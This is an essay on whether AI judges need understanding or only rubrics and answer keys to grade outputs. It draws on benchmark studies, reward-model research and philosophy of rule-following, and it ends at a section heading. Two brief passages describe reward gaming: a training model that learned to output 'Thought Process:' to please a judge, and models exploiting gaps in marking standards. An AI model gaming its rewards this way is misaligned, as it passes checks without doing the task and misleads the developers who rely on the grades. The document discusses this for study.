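# Whether AI systems can evaluate outputs by checking rules without understanding them

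## What an AI judge does and what is in dispute

An AI judge is a language model that grades the work of another system. The work may be an exam answer, a mathematical proof, a program or a short story, and the grade may be a number, a pass or fail, or a choice between two candidates. Developers adopted AI judges because paying people to read what models write is slow and expensive. Researchers disagree about whether a judge has to understand what it grades or only needs the right marking scheme. Part of the disagreement arises because people use words differently, especially "checking" and "understanding".

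The method's usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", dates from 2023, when *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) presented what it described as the first systematic study of the method. Six chatbots answered the questions in MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, and GPT-4, at the time OpenAI's strongest model, voted on which of two answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the human voters agreed with one another 81% of the time. This result, summarized in the paper as "over 80% agreement", did a lot to make the method respectable. But the result is about preferences, and it is a separate question how far such agreement shows that a grade is correct.

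### What goes in and what comes out

A developer writes a prompt that contains the task, the output to grade and some standard to grade it by. The judge writes back a verdict, usually with a few sentences of reasons. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes this as a function with four inputs (the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item and, optionally, reference answers) and three outputs (a result, an explanation and feedback). Criteria are the stated conditions an output has to meet, often with levels and points attached. A reference answer is a correct or exemplary answer to compare the output with.

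A judge's grading standard is everything it is given to grade by, whether criteria, an answer key, or both. Many papers call this a "rubric", but they define the word differently. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, includes the official answer in the rubric. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which has judges score students' solutions, treats the rubric and the reference answer as separate. So a claim about rubrics may actually be about answer keys.

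A judge can grade one output or compare several. To grade single answers, Zheng and colleagues prompt a model to act as an impartial judge, consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, explain itself briefly, and end with a rating from 1 to 10. Their prompt for pairs has almost the same wording but ends with a choice of A, B or a tie. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) calls these formats pointwise and pairwise, and adds a listwise format in which the judge ranks or selects from more than two candidates.

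Comparing two answers requires no fixed scale, but it produces a winner even when both are bad. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of systems, from 45 pairs for ten systems to 4,950 for a hundred. Scoring each answer separately avoids this growth, but Zheng and colleagues expected such scores to miss fine differences and to drift when the judge model changes. In a comparison, the order of the two answers can also sway the verdict. Their remedy was to run the judge twice with the order swapped and count a win only when the same answer won both times.

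Comparison may also be easier to game. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added features that judges tend to favour but that are unrelated to quality. This flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores.

### What AI judges do in 2026

AI judges were first used in benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Benchmarks need a judge for open-ended questions, though not for multiple-choice ones. Lin's tool, for instance, uses an expensive model once to extract the questions and marking scheme from a published examination, then uses cheaper models for all the grading.

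Judges also supply rewards for training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model produces several answers to a question, a checker marks each one, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe how this method has spread from mathematics and code to medicine, science and open-ended writing, where AI judges mark the answers using rubrics. Pairwise verdicts can also be used, since some training methods learn directly from preferences between two outputs. An error does more harm in training than in a benchmark, because the model learns whatever the judge rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite one case in which the judge tended to approve stock phrases that open a piece of reasoning, and by the end of training 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

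The third use is monitoring. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how online platforms use language models to label posts as "hate speech" or "incitement". OpenAI has proposed a framework in which a judge model grades ChatGPT's answers for political bias. The same paper lists proposals to use AI judges for reviewing scientific papers, marking student assignments and assessing job applications, so the work being judged is often a person's.

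### One question, four arrangements

How much a judge has to work out for itself depends on what it receives. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, chatbots were asked how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The inequality holds when x is between −15 and 5, so the solutions are the 19 integers from −14 to 4. One chatbot answered 19 in a single sentence. Another solved the inequality correctly and began listing the integers from −14 to 4, but gave the total as 20.

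A string-matching program compares each response with a reference answer, in this case "19". *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) used two versions of such a program. Exact match accepts a response only if it is identical to the reference answer, so it would fail both chatbots here because they answered in sentences. The looser version accepts any response that contains the reference answer. It would correctly pass the first chatbot and fail the second, but it would also pass "190" or "not 19 but 20". The program itself does no judging, because whoever wrote the key and the matching rule did it all in advance.

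If an AI judge is given the key instead, it has to find the final answer in the prose and decide whether that answer amounts to 19, but it does not have to be able to count the integers. This is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reference answers for factual tasks on which the judge may lack reliable knowledge.

Suppose the judge has no answer key, only criteria that give one mark for reducing the inequality to a range of x and one for counting the integers in that range correctly. The second chatbot earned the first mark, provided the judge can confirm that the range is right. But to decide whether the chatbot counted "correctly", the judge has to count the integers itself. The first chatbot showed no working. A strict marker would give it one mark, while a lenient one would give it both, reasoning that nobody gets to 19 without finding the range. The criteria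 do not settle which marker is right. The examiner could rewrite the second criterion as "states that there are 19", but the criteria would then contain the answer key.

A judge given neither an answer key nor criteria has to solve the problem, decide what makes a good answer, and then grade. Zheng and colleagues tested a similar case. Their prompt mentioned correctness and helpfulness and told GPT-4 to solve the question independently before comparing two chatbots' answers. GPT-4 repeated the second chatbot's working, including its miscount, and judged 20 to be correct. When they gave GPT-4 the question without the chatbots' answers, it answered 19.

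They then counted such failures on ten mathematics questions, showing GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders. It failed in 14 of 20 trials with the plain prompt, in 6 when told to solve the problem first, and in only 3 when given a reference answer. GPT-4 had produced that reference answer itself, without seeing the chatbots' attempts. The reference therefore contained nothing the model could not work out, but it spared the judge from having to do so with a wrong answer in view. Twenty trials on a 2023 model are weak evidence, and a 2026 model would be unlikely to miscount here, but harder questions still require the judge to work out a solution and compare the answers with it. Some judges are designed to do the first step separately. The Arena-Hard judge, one of those tested in *JudgeBench* (2024), has to write its own reference answer before it analyses anything.

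### Three activities that go by the name of checking

All of this passes for "checking against rules", and the phrase covers activities that differ a good deal in what they demand.

One kind of checking is executing a formal procedure. Lean, a proof assistant, takes a proof in a formal language and accepts or rejects it by fixed steps. A test suite runs a program and compares its output with the expected output. Neither requires interpretation while it runs, so this kind of checking has the strongest claim to be called checking without understanding. The interpretation happened earlier, when someone turned the problem into a formal statement or a set of tests. Gupta and Joshi note that Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but does not guarantee that the statement captures the intended problem.

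Comparing with a known answer looks just as mechanical until the same answer turns up in another form, 0.5 for 1/2, or "180 minutes" for "3 hours". The second example comes from Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, who tested three widely used rule-based checkers on answers to mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were right, but on average the checkers threw out 14% of the correct ones. (The labels behind these figures came from GPT-4o, itself an AI judge, whose verdicts closely matched human ones on a sample of 1,000.)

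Replacing a rule-based checker with a language model can change the main error from rejecting correct answers to accepting wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared the two on 500 mathematics problems. The rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 52 correct ones. In one case it rejected 0.028672 because the key gave the same number as 448/15625. The AI judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. The comparison covers only one judge and one model's answers, and the shift doesn't always occur. Gupta and Joshi cite a trained checker that accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of correct ones.

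Even when the correct answer is known, someone sometimes has to decide how exactly a response must match it. Thakur and colleagues give the example of naming the five Tudor monarchs, excluding Lady Jane Grey. The answer key is Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I. Their human markers counted "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" as wrong because it is underspecified. GPT-4 Turbo, which was given the key, rejected only about a third of the answers with this kind of fault. Plenty of teachers would have accepted such answers too.

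That decision already belongs to the remaining activity, applying a criterion stated in words, such as whether an explanation is clear, a post is harmful or a story earns its ending. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separate two difficulties with such criteria. A word can be ambiguous, with several distinct meanings, as "harmful" may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. It can also be vague, with one meaning but no sharp boundary, like "tall". A careful definition can resolve ambiguity but may leave vagueness, because even a detailed policy on emotional harm leaves borderline cases that the judge has to decide. Lean's reliability in checking proofs doesn't show that a model can grade essays reliably, because grading essays requires applying criteria of this kind.

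### What "understanding" could mean

People ordinarily say that a pupil understands fractions when she gets the sums right, can explain why, and still gets them right when the numbers change. This standard is loose and becomes stricter when the situation demands it. Nobody asks for a definition, because a person who shows one of these signs usually shows the others.

In a stricter, behavioural sense, understanding means being able to solve problems of the kind under judgment, apply the idea in a new setting, explain it, and recognise when an altered case calls for a different verdict. This sense is needed for language models because they can have one of these abilities without another, and researchers can test each separately. In a second example from Zheng and colleagues, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4, as judge, correctly wrote out the subtotals as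 100, 90 and 90, but then endorsed a chatbot's total of $295. When asked the question directly, it gave the correct total of $280. In this sense, there is no single answer to whether GPT-4 "understood" the sum, because it could solve the problem but failed to recognise the mistake when shown a wrong answer.

The philosophical sense concerns whether understanding requires more than any such list, perhaps a grasp of what the symbols are about or a conscious experience of seeing the point. Someone who thinks it does can accept every test result and still deny that the judge understands anything, while someone who thinks it doesn't will consider the question settled by the test results.

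Evidence from examinations, proofs, code and fiction can test only whether a judge understands in the behavioural sense. If a judge goes wrong as soon as a case changes slightly, there is little reason to credit it with understanding of any kind, but even a judge that never went wrong would leave the philosophical question largely unsettled. Introspection, meaning a model's access to its own internal states beyond what an observer could infer from its behaviour, is separate from understanding the work, and a judge might have either without the other.

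### The competing answers

Lin argues that criteria are enough, because a cheap model can apply a good written grading standard that includes the official answer as reliably as an expensive model can. The opposing view is that applying criteria takes understanding, because no wording decides every case in advance and the judge has to see what a criterion is for before it can tell whether an unfamiliar piece of work meets it. Others would set aside the question of understanding and measure only how often a judge is wrong, in which direction, and with what consequences.

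## The view that criteria are enough

The view that criteria are enough has a strong form and a more modest, divided form. The strong form holds that a piece of work can be graded correctly without anyone or anything understanding it. Its argument is that grading is a procedure, that something without understanding can carry out a procedure, and that the procedure is often short because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. The divided form holds that somebody must understand the subject to write the grading standard, but that applying the finished standard takes little or no further understanding. Lin defends the divided form. The case for the strong form comes mostly from older work in logic, philosophy and the theory of computation, and some of its premises are much better supported than others.

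### Procedures that need no insight

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, set out to prove that no general method can decide whether a formula of logic is provable. To do that, he had to define "method" exactly, and he did so by describing a person doing a calculation.

*Turing and Post on Computability* (Epstein and Carnielli, 1989) reprints the main passages. Turing's "computer" is a person who calculates, which was the usual meaning of the word in 1936. He writes symbols on squared paper. He can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance, and he has a finite number of symbols and "states of mind". The symbols in view and his state of mind determine what he does at each step. He may change a symbol or move his attention to a nearby square, and his state of mind may change. Because each step is this simple, a machine with one internal setting for each state of mind can do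 the same job.

One of Turing's illustrations is an example of checking. Readers of an ordinary mathematics paper recognise a theorem by its number at a glance. If a paper had a Theorem 157767733443477, they would have to compare two such numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking the figures off in pencil. A marker compares a long numerical answer with the key in the same way, and doesn't need to know what the number measures.

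Turing then found a way to leave out the states of mind. The computer can do one step, go away and forget all about the work, and still continue the calculation later if he has left himself a note with instructions for doing one more step and writing the next note. The note and the symbols on the paper determine everything that follows, so he doesn't need to remember what the calculation is for.

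The logician Emil Post independently reached a very similar analysis in the same year, describing a worker who moves along a row of boxes making and erasing marks. The worker receives the problem already in symbols, from "an outside agency", and Post did not address how the marks represent a meaningful problem. So the premise that a procedure can run without understanding holds when somebody has already turned the task into symbols and written rules for every case. This leaves open whether anyone could do that for a history essay.

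Every AI judge is a mechanical procedure in Turing's sense, because a language model is arithmetic done by a computer. But the rules it runs by are the billions of numbers set by its training, and the criteria in its prompt are only part of the input. So the fact that a judge runs on rules doesn't show that a dozen-line marking scheme is enough.

### Competence without comprehension

In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2009) draws a general lesson from Turing that he calls "competence without comprehension". Many of the human computers of Turing's day had mathematics degrees, but Turing saw that they didn't need to know what arithmetic was. Dennett sees the same pattern in Darwin. A cuckoo chick gets more food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest, but it doesn't need to know that this is the reason for its behaviour. On the strong form of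 the view, an AI judge is in the chick's position, because its grades are right for reasons it doesn't need to understand.

Dennett only partly supports the strong form, however. He was arguing against people who think minds have an ingredient no machine could have, and he holds that comprehension comes in degrees and grows out of parts that comprehend nothing. As a machine's competence grows, he writes, the claim that it has no comprehension at all "sounds less and less persuasive". A defender of the strong form can cite him on pocket calculators, and probably on programs that match strings. But if a judge coped well with essays unlike any in its past experience, Dennett's reasoning would support crediting it with some understanding.

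### Grading in the Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, also started from a person following rules, but he wanted to show that machines running programs do not understand. He imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and an English rulebook for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and some questions. The programs Searle had in mind answered questions about stories such as one in which a man orders a hamburger, receives it burnt, and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, any reader would know that he didn't, even though this isn't stated in the story. By following the rulebook, Searle passes back answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's, but he has no idea that they concern a restaurant. He concludes that running a program is never enough by itself to produce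 understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes his later summary that "no computer, qua computer, has anything the man does not have".

The people outside could also pass in a pupil's answer with the story and the question, and ask in Chinese whether the answer is right. This is one more question in Chinese, so Searle's description already covers it. The man in the room marks as well as a native speaker would, without knowing that he is marking. Searle is one of the best-known opponents of machine understanding, but he gives the strong form its clearest premise, because anyone who accepts his description must grant that correct grading without understanding is at least possible.

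The standard objection, which Searle calls the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, scratch paper and stock of symbols, does understand Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Searle adds that if the right inputs and outputs with a program in between were enough for having a mind, all sorts of things that plainly have no mind would count as having one.

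The computer scientist John McCarthy thought that Searle had confused a person with a process that the person carries out. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he compares the man in Searle's Chinese room to Mr. Hyde and the process to Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy contends that Jekyll does, if certain other conditions for understanding hold. Searle considered a version of this idea and rejected it. He replied that the part of the man that handles English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which.

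The room produces the same marks whether or not the systems reply is right. If the reply is right, however, the grading involved understanding after all, and the example no longer supports the strong form. It still supports the divided form, because the man who applies the rules understands no Chinese.

Even on Searle's own terms, the example supports less than it seems to. He stipulates a rulebook that works for every story and every question, including those nobody has asked yet, and no marking scheme covers nearly that much. The room would also pass any behavioural test of understanding. It could answer the pupil's question itself, explain the answer, and change its verdict if the hamburger had arrived perfectly cooked. The room therefore grades without understanding only in the philosophical sense, and the example gives no reason to expect good grading from a judge that fails the behavioural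 tests. The man also understands the English rules, which raises the question of whether anyone can apply a rule without understanding it.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

The remaining premise of the strong form is that a checker needs much less than a solver. A small puzzle shows why. Six towns, A to F, have eight roads between them: A–B, A–C, A–D, B–E, B–F, C–E, D–F and E–F. The task is to find a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every town exactly once.

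Suppose somebody proposes the route A–C–E–B–F–D–A. We can check it by ticking off the six towns and looking up the six roads. They are all there, so the answer is right. In the route A–B–F–E–C–D–A, five of the six roads exist, but there is no road from C to D, so that answer is wrong. A short program could make these checks without understanding what a town is.

Finding the trip can take much more work than checking it. Six towns allow 60 possible round trips, counting a trip and its reverse as one, and only one of them works on this map. We can find it without trying all 60, because C and D have only two roads each. The trip has to use all four of those roads, and then B can go in only one place. With 20 towns there are about 61 million billion possible round trips, but checking one still takes only 20 road look-ups. Good algorithms are far faster than trying every trip, but nobody knows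 a method that is fast on every large map.

Computer scientists express this difference with two classes of yes-or-no problem. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate, such as the list of towns, that a computer can check in that kind of time. Deciding whether a map has a Hamiltonian cycle is one of the hardest problems in NP, so a fast method for it would prove that P and NP are the same. Most researchers expect that they differ, but nobody has proved it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) cite P and NP when they write that for many problems finding a solution is "provably harder" than checking one. That claim is too strong for Hamiltonian cycles, because the gap depends on the unproved assumption that P and NP differ.

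Turing's paper shows a gap between checking a proof and deciding whether one exists, and this gap depends on no such assumption. A machine can list every provable formula in a standard system of logic by working through all the proofs, but no machine can determine for every formula whether it is provable. The search will eventually reach any formula that has a proof, but it may go on for ever if the formula has none. A marker who is given a proof can check each step mechanically, but has no procedure that always works for checking a bare claim that a formula is provable.

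### Learning to verify without learning to generate

All this concerns problems and procedures, whereas a language model learns to check from examples. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a model can learn to recognise right answers without learning to write them.

They studied reward models, which score responses so that training can favour the better ones. One type, the implicit reward model, is an ordinary language model that scores a response y to a prompt x by how much more likely the response has become since training began:

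r(x, y) = β ln [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here π is the model's probability of writing the response, π₀ is the original model's probability, and β is a positive constant. Since the score comes from these probabilities, it was natural to suspect that such a model is at a disadvantage on problems where writing a right answer is harder than recognising one.

Call the model a verifier with margin δ if every correct response scores at least δ higher than every incorrect one. The theorem is that a model can be such a verifier even if, on every prompt,

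π(correct) ≤ π₀(correct) × e^(δ/β)

so that its chance of writing a correct response has grown by no more than a constant factor. The reason is that the score depends on a ratio. Take the original model, multiply the probability of every correct response by e^(δ/β), and then scale all the probabilities down so that they add up to one. The scaling lowers every score by the same amount, so each correct response ends up exactly δ above each incorrect one. If the original chance of success was p, the new chance is

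p e^(δ/β) / (1 − p + p e^(δ/β))

and since the denominator is at least 1, this can't exceed the bound. Suppose the original model would write a correct round trip once in a billion attempts and the factor is 10. The new model would write one about once in 100 million attempts, which is still practically never, and yet it would rank every correct trip above every incorrect one.

The theorem shows that such a verifier can exist, but not that training will produce one. To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on graphs (sets of points and the connections between them) that each had at least one Hamiltonian cycle. For each graph, they paired an ordering of the points that formed a cycle with one that didn't. On graphs it had not seen, the trained model scored the correct ordering higher in 99.3% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. However, it did not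 write a correct cycle for any graph, including those it had trained on.

This is strong evidence that a model can recognise right answers without being able to produce them. The test was easy in some respects, because the model only had to rank a right answer above a wrong one, and the answers were bare lists of points. Another experiment by the same researchers suggests that this kind of recognition can be very shallow. They trained implicit reward models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed, and then reworded the responses. Accuracy was perfect on the original wording and about 2% on the paraphrases, far worse than guessing. The scores depended on particular words, and training that raised the score of one wording could lower the score of another with the same meaning. Explicit reward models, which compute a score from the model's internal representation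 of the whole response, made no mistakes on the paraphrases. The weakness is therefore specific to implicit scoring, but nobody could have detected it from the results on the original wording.

### What most answers lack

The argument from complexity works for round trips because the certificate is short and formal, and the definition of a Hamiltonian cycle determines what counts as correct on every possible map. Most of what AI judges read lacks these features. An essay on the causes of a war, for example, has no certificate of its quality and nothing like a list of roads to check it against. Even in formal problems, only some answers have certificates that are easy to check. A proposed round trip does, but there is no known short certificate that works in general for the answer "no round trip exists". A judge that receives that answer has to search for a trip, take the claim on trust, or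 ask for a proof.

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three gaps between producing and recognising. Complexity theory deals with the computational gap. The factual gap is the difference between remembering a name and picking it from a list. The aesthetic gap allows people to recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to write it. Arguments about P and NP don't apply to the last two gaps, so the claim that checking is easier in those cases needs separate evidence.

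There is some evidence that models learn to confirm a fact before they learn to supply it. One study found this pattern in models from four open families, which it trained on invented facts such as the cure for an imaginary disease. After further training on a changed answer, the models gave the new answer when asked for it but confirmed both the new answer and the old one. A model in that state, judging without an answer key, would accept the outdated answer. Recognition may therefore be easier to learn partly because a model can confirm a right answer without being able to reject a wrong one.

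Defenders of the strong form can reply that people should ask for work in a form that is easy to check. A developer can require a page reference for every quotation, a set of tests for every program, or a proof in a language that a proof assistant can read. This is sensible advice, and it extends the range of work that a mechanical checker can handle. But a program that can confirm that a quotation appears on the page still can't confirm that the quotation supports the claim. Whoever designs the required form also has to know what would count as adequate support, which is the job Post gave to his outside agency. This makes the strong form hard to tell apart from the divided one.

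### Judgement stored in advance

In the divided form, somebody has to do this preparatory work, and it is central to the argument. Lin writes that an examination "stores judgment that someone has already exercised". The examiners needed to understand the subject to decide what to ask, what a good answer contains and how much each part is worth. If the written standard preserves enough of those decisions, a marker only has to match answers against it. Understanding is then needed only once, when the standard is written, however many scripts there are to mark. In Lin's own experiment, though, the official answers kept the cheap judges reliable, and the criteria added very little.

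Dennett also gives this argument some support. He argues that language lets people take over competence that others developed in other places and earlier times, and pass on recipes and techniques they only partly understand. Many people can do long division but can't explain why it works. A marking scheme could be a similar tool, or, in Turing's terms, a note of instructions that an examiner leaves for a clerk who never knew the subject.

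But Turing's note works only because it determines the next step completely, and marking schemes often don't. For example, the criteria for the integer-counting question didn't specify whether a bare "19" should earn one mark or two. Sometimes examiners publish very little of their judgement. Eight of the 24 questions in Lin's experiment had no official answer, because the examining boards do not release keys for essays and translations.

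### Answers that nobody foresaw

A standard can also be clear and still fail when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. Suppose an examination asks for a proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The examiners expect a proof by induction, and their scheme gives one mark for checking the case n = 1 and two marks for showing that if the claim holds for one number it holds for the next. One pupil instead writes the sum out twice, forwards and then backwards underneath:

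1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1)
(2n − 1) + … + 3 + 1

Each column adds up to 2n and there are n columns, so twice the sum is 2n² and the sum is n². The proof is correct, but a marker who followed the marking scheme literally would give it no marks.

Examiners usually deal with this by adding a line such as "or any other valid method". The pupil can then get her three marks, but only if the marker can tell that her method is valid, which is the judgement the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

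A better reply is that standards can improve. The first time the forwards-and-backwards proof turns up, somebody who understands it adds it to the standard, and after that a judge only has to match answers against it. Somebody has to understand each new kind of answer, but there are far fewer kinds of answer than scripts. This is a strong argument for an examination that thousands of people sit. It is weaker where a judge supplies rewards for training, because a model in training keeps producing new kinds of answer, and some of them will earn high marks by exploiting a gap in the standard.

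Improving the standard also depends on someone noticing that it has failed. If a cheap judge does the marking, it must recognise that the pupil's proof is unusual and not simply wrong in order to send it to an expert or a stronger model. Recognising that a different case calls for a different verdict is part of understanding in the behavioural sense. The developer could instead have experts review a random sample of scripts, but this would leave some unusual answers wrongly marked.

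Defenders of the divided form can accept all this and still keep most of their position. Human markers with the same scheme miss unusual answers too, so a cheap judge only has to do about as well as the alternatives. Lin claims that grading takes almost no intelligence once the judge has a standard, not that it takes none. The cheap judges in Lin's experiment were small only in comparison with the most expensive models from the same companies, and Lin acknowledges that the results do not show how much weaker a judge could be before it stopped applying a standard properly. The argument about stored judgement therefore supports the claim that a good standard lowers the amount of understanding a judge needs, perhaps to a level that inexpensive models already have, which may be all that matters to a developer deciding which model to pay for.

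## The view that applying a rule takes understanding

An examiner who adds "or any other valid method" to a marking scheme could go further and write down which methods are valid. The marker would then have to decide whether a given proof uses one of them, and the examiner could write a rule for that as well. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century that rules of this kind never finish the job, and that whoever applies them has to contribute something the rules don't contain. The argument, often called the rule-following regress, has three steps:

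1. A rule stated in words does not by itself settle how it applies to a particular case.
2. A further rule for applying it is also stated in words, so it leaves the same gap.
3. People do apply rules, so something other than a rule must close the gap.

Anyone who concludes that a judge needs understanding also has to show that the "something" in step 3 is understanding. This last step is much harder to defend than the other three.

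### Rules for applying rules

Kant makes this argument in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He calls understanding the faculty of rules, and judgement the ability to tell whether something falls under a rule. He argues that logic can't supply general instructions for judgement, because those instructions would be more rules, and applying them would take judgement again. He concludes that judgement is a talent that people can exercise but not learn from instruction, so a school can teach pupils rules but not the ability to apply them.

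Kant describes a doctor, a judge and a statesman who know many excellent rules, and may even teach them well, but make mistakes when they apply them. He says they lack either natural judgement or enough practice with examples. His claim that nobody can teach judgement is therefore weaker than it sounds, since practice evidently improves it, and a language model gets its abilities from practice on a vast number of examples.

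In Kant's vocabulary, the stumbling doctor understands the rule in general but can't tell whether this patient falls under it. The behavioural sense of understanding covers both abilities. Kant also makes an exception for mathematics, because he thinks it can specify in advance the cases to which its rules apply. His argument is therefore no objection to a program that checks round trips on a map.

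In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), Carroll found the gap even in an argument with no loose wording. The Tortoise accepts (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. It does not yet accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other, and challenges Achilles to force it to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C, has him write it down, and points out that it could accept A, B and C and still not accept Z. So Achilles adds (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later his notebook is nearly full and the Tortoise still hasn't accepted Z.

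A marker is in the same position. She may agree that every valid proof earns three marks and that this proof is valid, but she still has to award the marks. An instruction to award them whenever those two things hold would only add another line to the scheme. At some point she has to act by drawing the conclusion, and adding premises can't replace that step.

But a computer can do this too. A proof assistant such as Lean doesn't need C as a premise, because its program moves from A and B to Z. Carroll's story supports step 3 well, and it also suggests that a mechanism could close the gap.

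### The pupil who adds two

The most discussed version of the argument comes from Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher has taught a pupil to write out series of numbers by adding the same amount each time, and has tested him on numbers up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to go on adding 2 beyond 1000, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, and the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. Perhaps he naturally understands the order as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and 6 up to 3000". Repeating the examples doesn't help, since they fit his reading as well as the teacher's. The teacher can say that he meant 1002 to come after 1000, but he can't have thought of every such step when he gave the order.

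An AI judge could surprise its developer by agreeing with the examiners on a thousand scripts and then disagreeing on the next. This could happen if it had been applying the criteria differently from the examiners, but in a way that happened to give the same marks on the first thousand.

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the puzzle a sharper form in 1982, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains at length. Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and somebody asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic says that the answer is 5, because what you have always meant by "plus" is a different function, quus:

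x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have done fits both functions. The sceptic asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus, and how that fact shows that you ought to answer 125 now. He does not dispute your arithmetic or your memory.

The obvious reply to the sceptic is that you were already disposed to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. This reply would also suit AI judges, since training gives a model dispositions, whatever else it gives. Kripke raises three objections. First, people's dispositions are finite, because people tire and die, while addition covers numbers too long for anyone to read. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes, so on this account someone who regularly forgets to carry would be correctly following a different rule. Third, a disposition determines what a person will answer, but the sceptic asked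 what she should answer.

For grading, the objection about mistakes matters most. Suppose training has left a judge inclined to give long essays higher marks. If its inclinations determined which rule it was following, it would be perfectly applying a rule that rewards length. To call its marks wrong, we need a standard outside the judge, such as the way competent examiners apply the criteria. Wittgenstein similarly remarks that we talk as if a machine's design already contained all its future movements, and forget that the parts can bend, break off or melt. We can call a broken machine's movement a fault only because we have an idea of what the machine was supposed to do.

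A trained disposition could still produce the right verdict every time. If Kripke's objections succeed, the disposition isn't what makes the verdict right, but this is as true of people as of models.

Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact about a speaker determines what she means by a word, and that nobody means anything by any word. Kripke finds this intolerable, and he reads Wittgenstein as proposing instead that we may say someone means addition by "plus" if her answers agree with ours in enough cases. A model could apparently meet that condition too.

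### Grasping a rule without interpreting it

Wittgenstein's own text suggests a less drastic answer. He states the paradox that any course of action can be made to fit a rule, then says that it rests on a misunderstanding. We give one interpretation after another, as if each would satisfy us until we thought of the next. For him, interpreting a rule means replacing one wording with another, and the new wording is no better supported than the old. He concludes that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and that it shows in what we call obeying the rule and going against it in actual cases. Scholars disagree about how to read the passage. Lane, in *Resolution in §201 of the Philosophical Investigations*, argues that it undermines itself and should not be read as opposing a definite theory of rule-following.

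Wittgenstein gives the example of a signpost, which people react to in a particular way because others have trained them to. He adds that this training explains only how they came to react that way. For the reaction to count as following the sign, there must also be a custom of using signposts regularly. Without a custom, there would be no difference between following a rule and merely thinking that one was following it. Wittgenstein also says that if he were asked to justify how he continues a pattern, his reasons would soon run out, and he would then act without reasons.

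Wittgenstein's account makes the choice between understanding and a trained disposition less sharp. He holds that to understand a language is to master a technique, and people master techniques by training. On his account, a trained way of reacting connects a rule to its application if it belongs to a practice in which some reactions are right and others wrong, and somebody who has mastered that practice already understands the rule.

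Readers who take understanding in the philosophical sense will feel that the subject has changed. They then need to show that what this sense adds helps anyone to apply a rule, and the regress doesn't show that. Wittgenstein considers the suggestion that we know how to go on by intuition, and answers that if an inner voice can guide me right, it can also guide me wrong.

It is harder to say whether an AI judge belongs to the practice. It learned from what people wrote and developers can correct it, but it has never taken an exam or faced the consequences of a mark. Two of Wittgenstein's examples suggest different answers. In one, a man runs one point of a pair of compasses along a line and draws a second line with the other point. He opens and closes the compasses as he draws, apparently with great precision, but nobody can find any regularity in what he does or learn to do it from him. Wittgenstein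 thinks we might deny that the first line is a rule for this man. The other example is calculating prodigies, who get the right answer but can't say how. Wittgenstein leaves open whether we should say that they don't calculate. An AI judge with erratic verdicts resembles the man with the compasses, even if its written reasons look careful. If its marks are accurate but its explanations are poor, it is closer to the prodigies, and I think few examiners would reject it for poor explanations alone.

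### No vehicles in the park

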